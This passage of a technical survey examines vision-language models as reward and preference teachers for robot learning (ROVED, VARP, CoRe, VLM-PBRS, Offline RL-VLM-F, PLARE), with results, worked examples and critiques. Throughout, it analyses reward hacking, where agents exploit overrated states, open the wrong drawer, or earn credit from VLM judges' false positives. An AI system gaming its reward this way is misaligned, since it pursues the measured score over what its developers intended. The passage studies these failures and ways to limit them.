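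Luu and colleagues did use a person, who compared 5 pairs of clips of a real Sawyer arm lifting a banana and 10 pairs of it opening a drawer. A program then extended those labels to 2,000 and 3,000 other pairs, respectively, using a pretrained video model to find similar clips. If one clip in a new pair resembled the winner of a labelled pair and the other resembled the loser, the program labelled the first as preferred. Policies trained on recordings with these labels succeeded in 80% of attempts at lifting the banana and 70% at opening the drawer, compared with 50% on both tasks when only the person's labels were used. The difference could be luck, since there were ten attempts per task, but labelling so few pairs would take a person only a minute or so.

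### Gemini as the costly teacher

In a separate test on a few tasks, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the costly teacher, with RL-VLM-F's two-call prompt and single images. ROVED matched or beat RL-VLM-F with 10,000 queries, compared with RL-VLM-F's 20,000.

A Gemini query took about 5 seconds, while ROVED's faster labeling method took less than 0.009 seconds per label. That is a difference of about 550 times, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as over three orders of magnitude. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports a similar gap, with CLIP taking about 5 milliseconds to process an image and a VLM taking 2 seconds to caption one. At 5 seconds each, 10,000 fewer queries save about 14 hours if they are sent one at a time.

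The comparison may overstate ROVED's advantage, because 20,000 queries is probably more than RL-VLM-F needs. Katkuri and colleagues' version learned to open the drawer with far fewer, though with a newer VLM and a more detailed prompt. Comparing the fewest queries each method needs to succeed would be more informative.

The test also didn't involve flipping labels, unless Ghosh and colleagues changed the threshold. With single images, the tanh limit on the reward keeps the divergence to 2.13 at most. This is below the flip threshold of 6.9, so the filter can only keep labels or set them aside. ROVED would need a lower threshold to flip labels with single images.

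### Reusing the adapted model on another task

Once the embedding model has adapted to one task, its added networks can be the starting point for another, though the policy and reward model still start from scratch. Ghosh and colleagues tested this transfer from opening a door to opening a drawer, and from closing a window to opening it. On the drawer task, ROVED matched PEBBLE using 2,500 costly labels to PEBBLE's 25,000, a 90% reduction. The smallest reduction they observed was 75%.

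Most of that saving comes from ROVED itself rather than the transfer. ROVED needed 5,000 labels on the drawer task without transfer, and reusing the adapted networks halved that number. Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern with PrefVLM, which needed 500 labels with transfer and 1,000 without, compared with 2,000 for PEBBLE. These figures also leave out the labels used for the first task, which are worth collecting only if that task was worth learning anyway or several others follow.

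The tasks in each pair were closely related and used the same simulated arm. The action-prediction loss teaches the added networks how that arm moves, which should help with any task that uses the same arm and camera. Transfer to another robot would be a much harder test.

An alternative is to train the labeller before the first task. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare robot behaviour given a written instruction, using preferences derived without human labels. The model gave accurate preferences on simulated tasks and instructions outside its training data, so a new task didn't need its own human labels.

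## Limiting the harm of a wrong reward model: VARP, CoRe and VLM-PBRS

ROVED's filter removes some wrong labels from training, but others always get through, and even with perfect labels the reward model can still be wrong about states that no label covers. VARP, CoRe and VLM-PBRS are designed to limit the harm these errors do to the policy. VARP shows the VLM more of the robot's movement and takes the agent's current behaviour into account when training the reward model. CoRe combines the learned reward with one written in code. VLM-PBRS adds the learned reward to a true success signal, in a form that cancels out over an episode.

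### Why the agent finds the errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead the agent, because the agent seeks the highest predicted reward. Suppose 100 positions of the arm are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average error is close to zero, but the position with the highest predicted reward will typically be overrated by about 0.25. Training then makes the agent go there more often. An underrated position usually does less harm, since the agent can often reach the goal another way.

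New labels can correct the mistake. As the agent visits the overrated position, images of it enter the buffer, and if the VLM labels them correctly, the reward for that position will fall at a later session. But if the VLM also overrates the position, its labels will reinforce the error at every session.

An early experiment in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) corrupted a correct reward in two ways. Labelling some failures as successes (false positives) sharply reduced performance, while labelling some successes as failures (false negatives) did much less damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same pattern in games where the agent had to complete a series of subgoals. One version of the reward omitted a share of the subgoals. The other rewarded all of them but also gave a small one-off bonus at the same share of map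 locations, and this did more harm. The comparison is a little unfair, because 10% of the map locations is many more than 10% of the subgoals.

Huang and colleagues also trained agents on similarity scores from embedding models. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward even for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents trained on the two similarity rewards scored 41% and 49% lower than agents given a simple bonus for exploring. The researchers then gave each reward only once, above a high threshold, and reduced it for instructions that triggered too often. These changes helped in two of the games. In the grid-world game Minigrid, they raised one method's score from 12.4 to 37.5, but the exploration bonus alone scored 55.5.

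Generative VLMs have the same problem when they judge success directly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to judge from a video of each episode whether the robot had completed the task. On Meta-World's Assemble-Nut task, the agent collected more and more predicted reward over five runs without ever succeeding. On a can-moving task, the VLM wrongly reported success in 26% of unfinished clips, often as soon as the robot picked up the can.

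Larger models make similar mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro on 40 robot tasks. Agents reached 50% success on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. Most failures were reward hacking. The models missed brief events, misjudged partly visible objects, and gave credit when something only looked close to the goal. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, but only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer.

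### Fewer false positives

The simplest remedy is to set a stricter threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the VLM's probability of answering "yes" is above 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this produced far fewer false positives than using the VLM's yes-or-no answer.

Gumbsch and colleagues rewrite the task instruction instead. A second VLM sees the first one's mistakes on three demonstrations and proposes a new wording, which the program keeps if it scores better on

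$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

Because the weight is small, the main aim by far is to avoid false positives. On the can task, the new instruction eliminated false positives on the demonstrations but reduced the share of successes that the VLM recognised from 100% to 69%. The policy still learned much better. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after roughly 100 episodes was about 20% higher than with the original instruction.

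The demonstrations all end in success, so they contain unfinished attempts but few of the strange failures an agent finds by itself. Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained their own reward model, SOLE-R1, only on expert videos and reversed versions of them, instead of also including other kinds of failed attempts.

### When success and failure rise together

An agent can exploit a reward model even while its success rate improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, started with a policy that could sometimes open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it further with different rewards. They also counted how often it failed by opening the upper drawer instead. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are pretrained models that score videos of robots:

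| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Judged by the success rate alone, Robometer would have seemed to be working. Given one success and one failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time overall, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

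The reason is that most failures achieve little and score low, so opening the wrong drawer looks good by comparison. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training that maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each behaviour $\tau$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

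$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored its group's average and $\beta$ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures would also rise, from 14% to 23%, even though Robometer ranks them slightly below successes.

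This suggests running the initial policy before training, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check is harder to use when an agent starts from random movements, because it rarely opens any drawer. In that case, it would make sense to repeat the check once the agent begins to move things.

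Luo and colleagues also found a way to correct the reward in simulated training. After each attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, and training with this reward worked about as well as training with true task completion. On a real Franka arm, policies trained in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials with the ordinary Robometer reward and 11% with the corrected one.

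### VARP: drawing the path on the picture

*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) builds on RL-VLM-F by drawing the gripper's path on the final images that the VLM compares. A final image alone can't show whether the arm went straight to the handle or wandered around first. VARP records the path during the episode, projects it onto the image using the camera's position and settings, and draws it as a line that runs from bright yellow at the start to a darker colour at the end. The VLM, GPT-4o, compares two of these images with RL-VLM-F's two-call prompt.

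The sketches raised label accuracy from 68% to 84% on pairs with nearly identical final images. They helped most on pairs of episodes with similar true rewards, which were also the hardest for RL-VLM-F's VLMs to compare. A sketched line shows the gripper's path, but not its speed or whether it held the object firmly.

The second part of VARP changes how the reward model learns. It adds a term to the usual preference loss:

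$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} - \lambda\, \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation is the total predicted reward of an episode under the current policy $\pi$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. Singh and colleagues argue that this term prevents the reward model from giving large rewards to unsuccessful behaviour. However, the return is computed from the reward model's own predictions, so it doesn't measure success, and lowering this loss raises the predicted reward for whatever the agent currently does.

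Suppose the agent always hovers beside the drawer handle, and a single label ranks pulling the drawer above hovering. Rewards range from −1 to 1. With the preference loss alone, the learned reward would move towards 1 for pulling and −1 for hovering. The added term pushes the reward for hovering up with strength $\lambda$, while the label pushes it down with strength $1-P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that pulling is better. The two balance when $1-P=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.3$, hovering ends up with a reward of 0.15. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or more, its reward reaches 1, the same as pulling.

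A correct label therefore keeps the reward for hovering below the reward for pulling, but the agent has less incentive to change. Nothing keeps the reward for hovering low if no label compares it with a better behaviour, or if the VLM mistakenly labels hovering as better. In the second case, the added term strengthens the mistake, because an agent that exploits an overrated behaviour performs it all the time.

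The term may still help in other cases, because raising rewards for familiar behaviour lowers the relative reward of unfamiliar states, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Some of the effect may also be harmless, because the reward model can reduce the loss by adding the same amount to every reward. This changes no preference and, if all episodes are equally long, doesn't change which policy is best.

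### What VARP's tests measured

Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to test VARP on opening a drawer, scoring a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The arm started at random positions and was sometimes outside the picture, so the setup was less favorable than in RL-VLM-F's original experiments. Success rates rose from below 50% with ordinary preference labels to around 80% with VARP. Episode rewards also rose by about 27%, but they are weaker evidence because Singh and colleagues define them as totals of the learned reward, which the added term raises directly.

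That test combined the sketches with the added term, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the policy. Singh and colleagues tested the term separately with a scripted teacher. The measured mismatch between the learned reward and the true one fell from 0.35 to 0.15, and returns on simulated walking and running tasks rose by 20–30%. But a scripted teacher corrects the reward model whenever a query covers a mistake the agent is exploiting. A VLM that repeatedly misreads the same scene would be a harder test of a term that favours current behaviour.

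### CoRe: a code reward and a correction

VARP relies on one learned reward. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), presented at ICML in July, adds two rewards together. The first, called the formal reward, is code written by a language model. The second, called the residual, is a network that takes images as input and is trained on a VLM's preferences. The code can express simple distances, such as how far a hammer is from a nail, while the residual can capture things that are hard to write down, such as the shape of a folded cloth.

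The formal reward improves during training. GPT-4.1 mini writes four versions at a time from a description of the task and the state variables. The program keeps the version that most often gives a higher total reward to the segment the VLM preferred. This comparison takes almost no time because it doesn't require training a policy for each version. After each update, the program relabels the replay buffer.

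The usual alternative is to train a policy with each version of the reward and keep the version whose policy completes the task most often. Ni and colleagues show how this can go wrong on a hammering task. The best-scoring reward puts most weight on the nail, and the robot learns to hit it with the handle of the hammer. A VLM that watches the video can prefer the robot that uses the head. But CoRe still chooses its first formal reward by task completion, so it needs a way to measure completion before training begins.

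### Videos and frame weights

For each label, the VLM (Gemini-2.0-Flash) compares two 20-step segments, using three frames from each and images of the starting scene and the goal. The label can mark either segment as preferred, or the pair as tied or incomparable. CoRe excludes incomparable pairs when training the residual, and gives each segment in a tied pair a label of one half. Ties barely affect which version of the code CoRe chooses, because a version gets half a point for a tie whichever segment it ranks higher.

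Videos mainly helped by reducing abstentions:

| What the VLM compared | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

About one query in seven still produced a wrong label.

A label for 20 steps doesn't show which step mattered, so the VLM also judges how close to completion the task is in each frame. The program fills in values for the frames between and normalises them to add up to 1, giving a set of weights $W$ for each segment. The residual's loss is

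$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \alpha\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W^0\,\|\,\hat R^0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(W^1\,\|\,\hat R^1)\big]$$

Here $\hat R$ is the set of predicted rewards for the frames in a segment, which must also add up to 1 for the comparison to make sense. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets match. Suppose a segment had only three frames, with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the network predicted a reward of 1/3 for each. The divergence would be 0.20. Ni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5, so this segment would add 1.0 to the loss, more than the 0.69 that a label adds when the network has no preference.

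The weights add up to 1 whether the segment shows success or failure. They therefore help the network distribute reward within a segment, while the preference labels have to determine which segment should get more reward in total.

The weights are fairly inaccurate. On expert recordings, their rank correlation with true progress averaged 0.48 across ten tasks, where 1 is a perfect match. The residual's own reward reached 0.77 with the weights and 0.56 without them, so the network evidently combined the two kinds of information into a better reward than the weights alone. CoRe's full reward reached 0.88. However, Liang and colleagues' warning about successful recordings applies here, because any score that rises with time would do well on this test.

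### CoRe's results

Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on seven Meta-World tasks and three tasks with cloth, rope or water, with three runs each. As in RL-VLM-F, they hid the robot arm and moved the camera to show the objects clearly. On the Meta-World tasks, CoRe averaged 99.0% success with 500 labels per task. RL-VLM-F averaged 56.8% with 5,000 labels, and ERL-VLM averaged 37.0% with about 4,900. Eureka, which only writes reward code, averaged 75.5%. The benchmark's own dense reward reached 99.3%.

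CoRe was also cheaper and faster to train, at $0.37 in API charges and about two hours per run, compared with $0.79 and nearly seven hours for RL-VLM-F. This is because it needs a tenth as many labels, although each CoRe query contains eight images.

The ablations show what each part achieved on the seven Meta-World tasks:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| First formal reward | 53% |
| Formal reward after four revisions | 83% |
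| Residual without frame weights | 42% |
| Residual with frame weights | 59% |
| Formal reward and residual | 99% |

The combination does much better than either part alone. On Button Press, the revised formal reward reached 59% and the residual reached 9%, while the two together reached 100%. On the cloth, rope and water tasks, the residual did better than the formal reward, probably because a few coordinates describe a rigid object much better than a soft one.

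Ni and colleagues then matched the simulator to a real set-up, trained policies in it and ran them on UR5 arms, 20 times per task. Policies trained with CoRe opened the drawer in 90% of trials and hammered the nail in 80%, compared with 65% and 35% for RL-VLM-F. These results show that the policies transfer well to a real robot, but the learning from VLM feedback took place only in simulation.

CoRe limits both rewards to between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither can completely outweigh the other. If the formal reward is a full point higher for a good state than for a bad one, the residual can at most cancel that difference. But if the formal reward is nearly the same for both, a mistake in the residual determines which one the agent seeks. A consistent mistake by the VLM is worse, because the same labels train the residual and select the formal reward, which then offers much less protection than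 an independent reward would.

### Potential-based shaping

VLM-PBRS (Müller and Kudenko, June 2026) gives a stronger guarantee than VARP or CoRe, but it needs a correct success signal. The signal can be sparse, for example 1 at each step when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. The preference model only helps the agent reach the states that this signal rewards.

It does this by serving as a potential, a function $\Phi(s)$ that estimates how promising a state is. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the true reward $R$ plus a shaping reward:

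$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. To see the effect over a whole episode of $T$ steps, discount the shaping rewards and add them up:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

Each positive term except the last cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves

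$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best even if the potential is completely wrong. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999.

Suppose the reward model overrates hovering beside the handle and gives it 0.7. If this score is used as an ordinary reward with a discount of 0.99, hovering forever is worth $0.7/(1-0.99) = 70$. If it is used as a potential, the agent gets a bonus for arriving, but each further step of hovering earns $0.99\times0.7-0.7=-0.007$.

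### What the guarantee requires

The first requirement is a true task reward. Without one, the shaped return would be $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every policy, so opening the drawer would earn the agent no more than doing nothing. SOLE-R1 can't use shaping this way because it supplies the only reward its agents get. Schroeder and colleagues tried a potential-based version and found that the plain progress score was enough.

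The potential must also be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return, and the agent can gain by finishing in an overrated state. This term is small in long episodes, since $0.99^{500}$ is less than 0.007, but it could matter in an episode that ends after 20 steps.

Finally, the program has to account for changes in the potential. Suppose a state's potential is 0.2 when the agent enters it, and refitting the reward model raises it to 0.7 before the agent leaves. If the program then subtracts 0.7, the terms no longer cancel, and the agent wrongly loses 0.5. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the program subtracts the potential the state had when the agent entered it. VLM-PBRS instead recomputes every stored shaping reward after each refit, so that all transitions in the buffer use the same potential.

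The critic still has to catch up. Applying the same sum from any state onwards shows that shaping lowers the value of every action there by $\Phi(s)$:

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The ranking of actions stays the same, but after a refit the critic's estimates still contain the old potential while the stored rewards contain the new one. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that this mismatch may slow learning when the potential changes often.

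The guarantee doesn't cover how long the agent will take to find the best policy. A bad potential can make the route to the drawer look unrewarding, and an agent that has never opened the drawer has no evidence to the contrary, so it might never learn otherwise in a limited training run.

### VLM-PBRS in practice

The preference model learns from single images with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. A sigmoid then limits its output to between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for success. If an episode ends at the goal, the last step therefore earns at least $1-0.9=0.1$, so the agent is never penalized for finishing the task.

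Müller and Kudenko tested the method on four Meta-World tasks and three in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of other objects. The VLMs were small enough to run on one graphics card, and the program sent 20 pairs every 4,000 steps. Sending five pairs worked worse, but 40 brought little further benefit. For comparison, they trained agents on the success signal alone and on the success signal plus RL-VLM-F's learned reward. These were the results on the five tasks where the labels were better than chance, with five runs per task:

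| Task | Correct labels | Success signal plus RL-VLM-F's reward | VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Open a window | 55% | Helped | Helped |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Helped | Helped |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Helped |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Helped |

Label accuracy didn't predict where the ordinary learned reward would interfere. The reward helped on the window task, where only 55% of the labels were correct, but did harm on the burner task, where 70% were correct. VLM-PBRS learned faster on the button task than an agent with the hand-written dense reward, though it learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen than on the Meta-World tasks.

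For opening a drawer or a door, the labels were no better than chance, and VLM-PBRS was only slightly better than the success signal alone. In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko used a program to control how many labels were wrong and ran each setting 20 times. Learning sped up clearly once 60% of labels were correct. When every label was wrong, the agent at first did worse than with the success signal alone, but it still learned the task.

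Surprisingly, agents with wrong labels eventually outperformed those with only the success signal. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any potential may encourage exploration. Another possible cause is the replay buffer, which held 200,000 steps for VLM-PBRS and a million for the success signal alone. Some of VLM-PBRS's advantage on other tasks may therefore not come from the VLM's labels. Training agents on the success signal alone with the smaller buffer would test this.

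### Which errors still get through

| Method | What it needs besides images and a goal | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| VARP | The gripper's path and the camera's settings | The agent already does something the VLM overrates, and the added term raises its reward further |
| CoRe | Descriptions of the state variables, a goal image, and a way to measure task completion before training | The VLM makes the same mistake repeatedly, which affects both rewards |
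| VLM-PBRS | A correct success signal throughout training | The success signal is wrong, or a bad potential delays the first success |

The three methods respond differently to the wrong-drawer failure. With VARP, the sketch may help the VLM see that the gripper went to the upper drawer, but if the VLM prefers that episode anyway, no term in the reward model's loss counteracts the mistake. In CoRe, code that measures the position of the middle drawer would favour opening the correct drawer, unless the VLM's mistaken labels lead the program to select different code. With VLM-PBRS, the potential might lead the agent to open the upper drawer early in training, but only opening the middle drawer earns the true reward.

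VLM-PBRS is therefore the safest choice when the success signal can be trusted. A sensor on the drawer could provide such a signal, but a sensor for a well-folded cloth is much harder to build. Even a simulator's signal can be incomplete. Ni and colleagues found that agents trained on Meta-World's sparse reward for hammering also learned to hit the nail with the handle. Shaping would preserve that solution, because the reward counts it as success. Using a VLM as the success detector would bring back the false positives that Gumbsch and colleagues saw, and shaping would then preserve the policy that best exploits them.

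## Learning from recorded data: Offline RL-VLM-F, PLARE and Robometer

VARP, CoRe and VLM-PBRS all deal with an agent that keeps finding new errors in its reward as it acts. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until training is over. This suits real robots, because trial and error is slow and sometimes dangerous, and many laboratories already have recordings. The recordings usually lack rewards, which a VLM can help to supply.

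Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, adapted RL-VLM-F to this setting and called the result Offline RL-VLM-F. PEBBLE's loop shrinks to a single pass:

1. Draw random pairs of images from the recordings and have the VLM label them, using RL-VLM-F's two-call prompt.
2. Train the reward model on all the labels until it converges.
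3. Score every recorded step once with the finished reward model.
4. Train the policy on the scored recordings.

ERL-VLM's Sawyer experiment followed the same procedure with ratings. Relabelling takes very little compute in this setting. Venkataraman and colleagues' real-robot test, for example, had only 26,158 recorded steps to score. The critic also never has to adjust to a changing reward. However, the labels cover only what the recordings show. If the new policy jams the drawer in a way that no recording contains, no later feedback session will correct the reward.

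A finite dataset can be scored without a reward model. In *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a VLM receives a sequence of images with the actions taken and scores each action from 0 to 10. The number of VLM calls grows with the size of the dataset.

### Why the policy has to stay near the data

The critic in SAC learns from a target that includes its estimated value of the action the current policy picks in the next state. If that estimate is too high during online training, the agent tries the action, gets little reward, and the estimate falls. An agent learning only from recordings can't try the action. Suppose no recording shows the arm yanking the handle sideways, and the critic greatly overestimates that action's value. The policy moves towards yanking, the inflated value spreads to earlier states, and the data contains nothing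 to correct it.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid this by never evaluating an action that is absent from the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate the value of the best recorded actions in a state. Its loss is an asymmetric squared error:

$$\mathcal L_V = \big|\tau - \mathbb 1(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

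With $\tau = 0.5$, this is ordinary regression and $V$ settles at the average. With a higher $\tau$, the loss penalises underestimating a good action more than overestimating a bad one, so $V$ rises towards the value of the best action in the data. Suppose the gripper is at the handle in ten recordings. In nine it hovers, which has a value of 2, and in one it pulls, which has a value of 10. $V$ settles at 2.8 with $\tau = 0.5$, at 6 with $\tau = 0.9$, and at 9.3 with $\tau = 0.99$.

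The critic then learns from a target that contains no new action:

$$\mathcal L_Q = \big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

This loss is the ordinary squared error, which is symmetric and so averages over chance outcomes. A drawer might slide open once because of a lucky bump, and an asymmetric loss would attribute that luck to the action itself.

Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions, each with a weight of $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. In the example with $V = 6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, pulling has a weight of 7.4 and hovering 0.14. A policy trained with these weights pulls 86% of the time; with plain imitation, it would pull 10%. If every step had the same reward, all the weights would be nearly equal and IQL would become plain imitation.

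Because values pass backwards from state to state, IQL can also combine pieces of different recordings, which researchers call stitching. For example, one recording may show the arm reaching the handle and stopping, and another may start at the handle and open the drawer. *SFO* (Beck, 2025) argues that preferences between whole trajectories make stitching harder, presumably because marking the first recording as worse also penalizes the useful movement to the handle. Beck instead collects VLM feedback on short pieces, removes those that lead up to a failure, and has the policy imitate the rest.

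### A constant reward often does as well

Venkataraman and colleagues tested Offline RL-VLM-F on CartPole, Open Drawer, Soccer and Straighten Rope. Each task had three datasets: one from random actions, one from a partly trained agent ("medium") and one from a fully trained agent ("expert"). The table shows average success rates (%) over three runs on the two Meta-World tasks. All columns except behaviour cloning use IQL.

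| Task and data | True reward | Offline RL-VLM-F | Constant reward | Behaviour cloning | CLIP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, random | 99 | 91 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Open Drawer, medium | 95 | 85 | 84 | 88 | 24 |
| Open Drawer, expert | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Soccer, random | 30 | 23 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Soccer, medium | 19 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 16 |
| Soccer, expert | 42 | 42 | 41 | 41 | 28 |

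The VLM's labels clearly helped only with random data. On the better datasets, giving every step the same reward worked about as well. The same was true on Straighten Rope, but on CartPole the labels also helped with medium data. Good offline performance on good recordings is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

For the random datasets, Venkataraman and colleagues reused the labels released with RL-VLM-F instead of having a VLM label the recordings. This weakens the results, because the reward model was probably trained on much better behaviour than the recordings contained. It might have learned less from labels for those recordings alone.

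They also tested how many wrong labels the method tolerates by flipping some of the true labels. They conclude that it is robust to 25% errors. For the drawer, that holds with random data (99% success) but not with medium data (52%). When they made errors more likely for similar images, success was 0% with random data and 2% with medium data. Gemini's errors also concentrate on similar images, but its labels gave 91% and 85% success, so the simulated errors were evidently much harsher.

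### Pulling a sleeve over an arm

In the real-robot test, a Sawyer arm had to pull one sleeve of a garment up to the shoulder. The data consisted of 485 attempts, including failures, recorded in an earlier study with people. GPT-4o compared 4,000 random pairs of camera images, while the reward model and the policy learned from three-dimensional point clouds of the cloth and arm, recorded at the same moments as the images. This works because a preference between two moments holds regardless of which sensor recorded them.

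Venkataraman and colleagues compared the policy with DP3, a strong behaviour cloning method, using three garments and five trials per garment. On a manikin, both methods covered about 90% of the arm. On a second robot's arm, which pointed away from the body, Offline RL-VLM-F covered 83% and DP3 covered 32%. DP3 kept moving forward instead of following the forearm, and the sleeve often got stuck.

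Neither arm appeared in the recordings, so the result shows useful generalisation. The VLM's contribution is unclear, because the two methods also differ in how they represent and train the policy. Running IQL with a constant reward on the robot would have helped separate these effects.

GPT-4o sometimes failed to detect that the robot was holding the garment and described the person as already dressed. It also described a hanger that wasn't there, and it was poor at judging the first steps of an attempt because the cloth had barely moved. To avoid near-identical pairs, Venkataraman and colleagues compared only images that were at least a set number of steps apart.

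The same laboratory then studied people who move their arms while the robot dresses them. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a policy from simulation on eight people and collected 192 recordings. They combined 4,000 VLM labels with 4,000 time-based labels that rank the later image of an attempt higher. The time-based labels are reliable while the sleeve keeps moving up but wrong when it catches on the arm. The VLM's labels are noisy in ambiguous scenes. Hao and colleagues added a hand-written penalty for excessive force and fine-tuned the policy with IQL.

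In a study with 12 participants and 264 trials, the fine-tuned policy covered 85% of the arm on average. The procedure is a single, very large round of feedback in which the policy acts, the VLM labels the results, and the policy learns from them. It could be repeated with recordings of the improved policy, though each round takes participants' time.

### PLARE: preferences without a reward model

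Tung Luu and three colleagues presented PLARE in July 2025 in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling*. PLARE removes both the reward model and the critic. It trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences using contrastive preference learning, a method Joey Hejna and colleagues published in 2024.

The method relies on a property of the objective that SAC uses. For the best policy under that objective, $\alpha \log \pi(a\mid s)$ equals the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than the value of the state. The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. With $\sigma^+$ for the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ for the other, the loss is

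$$\mathcal L = -\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in the others. If $\lambda$ were 1, only the difference between the two scores would matter, so the policy could make both segments less likely and shift towards actions that no recording contains. A $\lambda$ below 1 discourages this. Suppose the scores are −2.0 for the preferred segment and −1.8 for the other. With $\lambda = 0.5$, raising both scores by 1 lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.04. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss would stay at 0.80.

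Gemini receives only three frames from each segment, but 10,000 comparisons still took about ten hours. The loss covers every action in the segment, so the policy also learns from movements between those frames, which were not in Gemini's input.

Luu and colleagues used 2,500 recorded episodes per Meta-World task, about half of them successful. The table gives success rates in per cent over four runs. RL-VLM-F and the CLIP reward used IQL, and the last row shows PLARE's training method with a scripted teacher.

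| Method | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 62 | 49 | 39 | 58 | 52 |
| CLIP reward | 63 | 62 | 47 | 66 | 60 |
| RL-VLM-F | 67 | 65 | 49 | 65 | 62 |
| PLARE | 85 | 66 | 59 | 71 | 70 |
| Scripted teacher | 87 | 84 | 57 | 85 | 78 |

PLARE and RL-VLM-F learned from the same Gemini labels, so the difference comes from how the two methods used those labels. Between 69% and 81% of the labels were correct. The scripted teacher's lead on Sweep Into and Door Open suggests that wrong labels were the main limit on those tasks. Leaving out pairs that Gemini labeled equal raised success by one to five points.

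Some of PLARE's lead may come from tuning. For each task, Luu and colleagues chose the best rate of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A single rate would still have given an average of about 69%, so this choice mattered little. But they note that RL-VLM-F's reward model probably needed more tuning for offline use.

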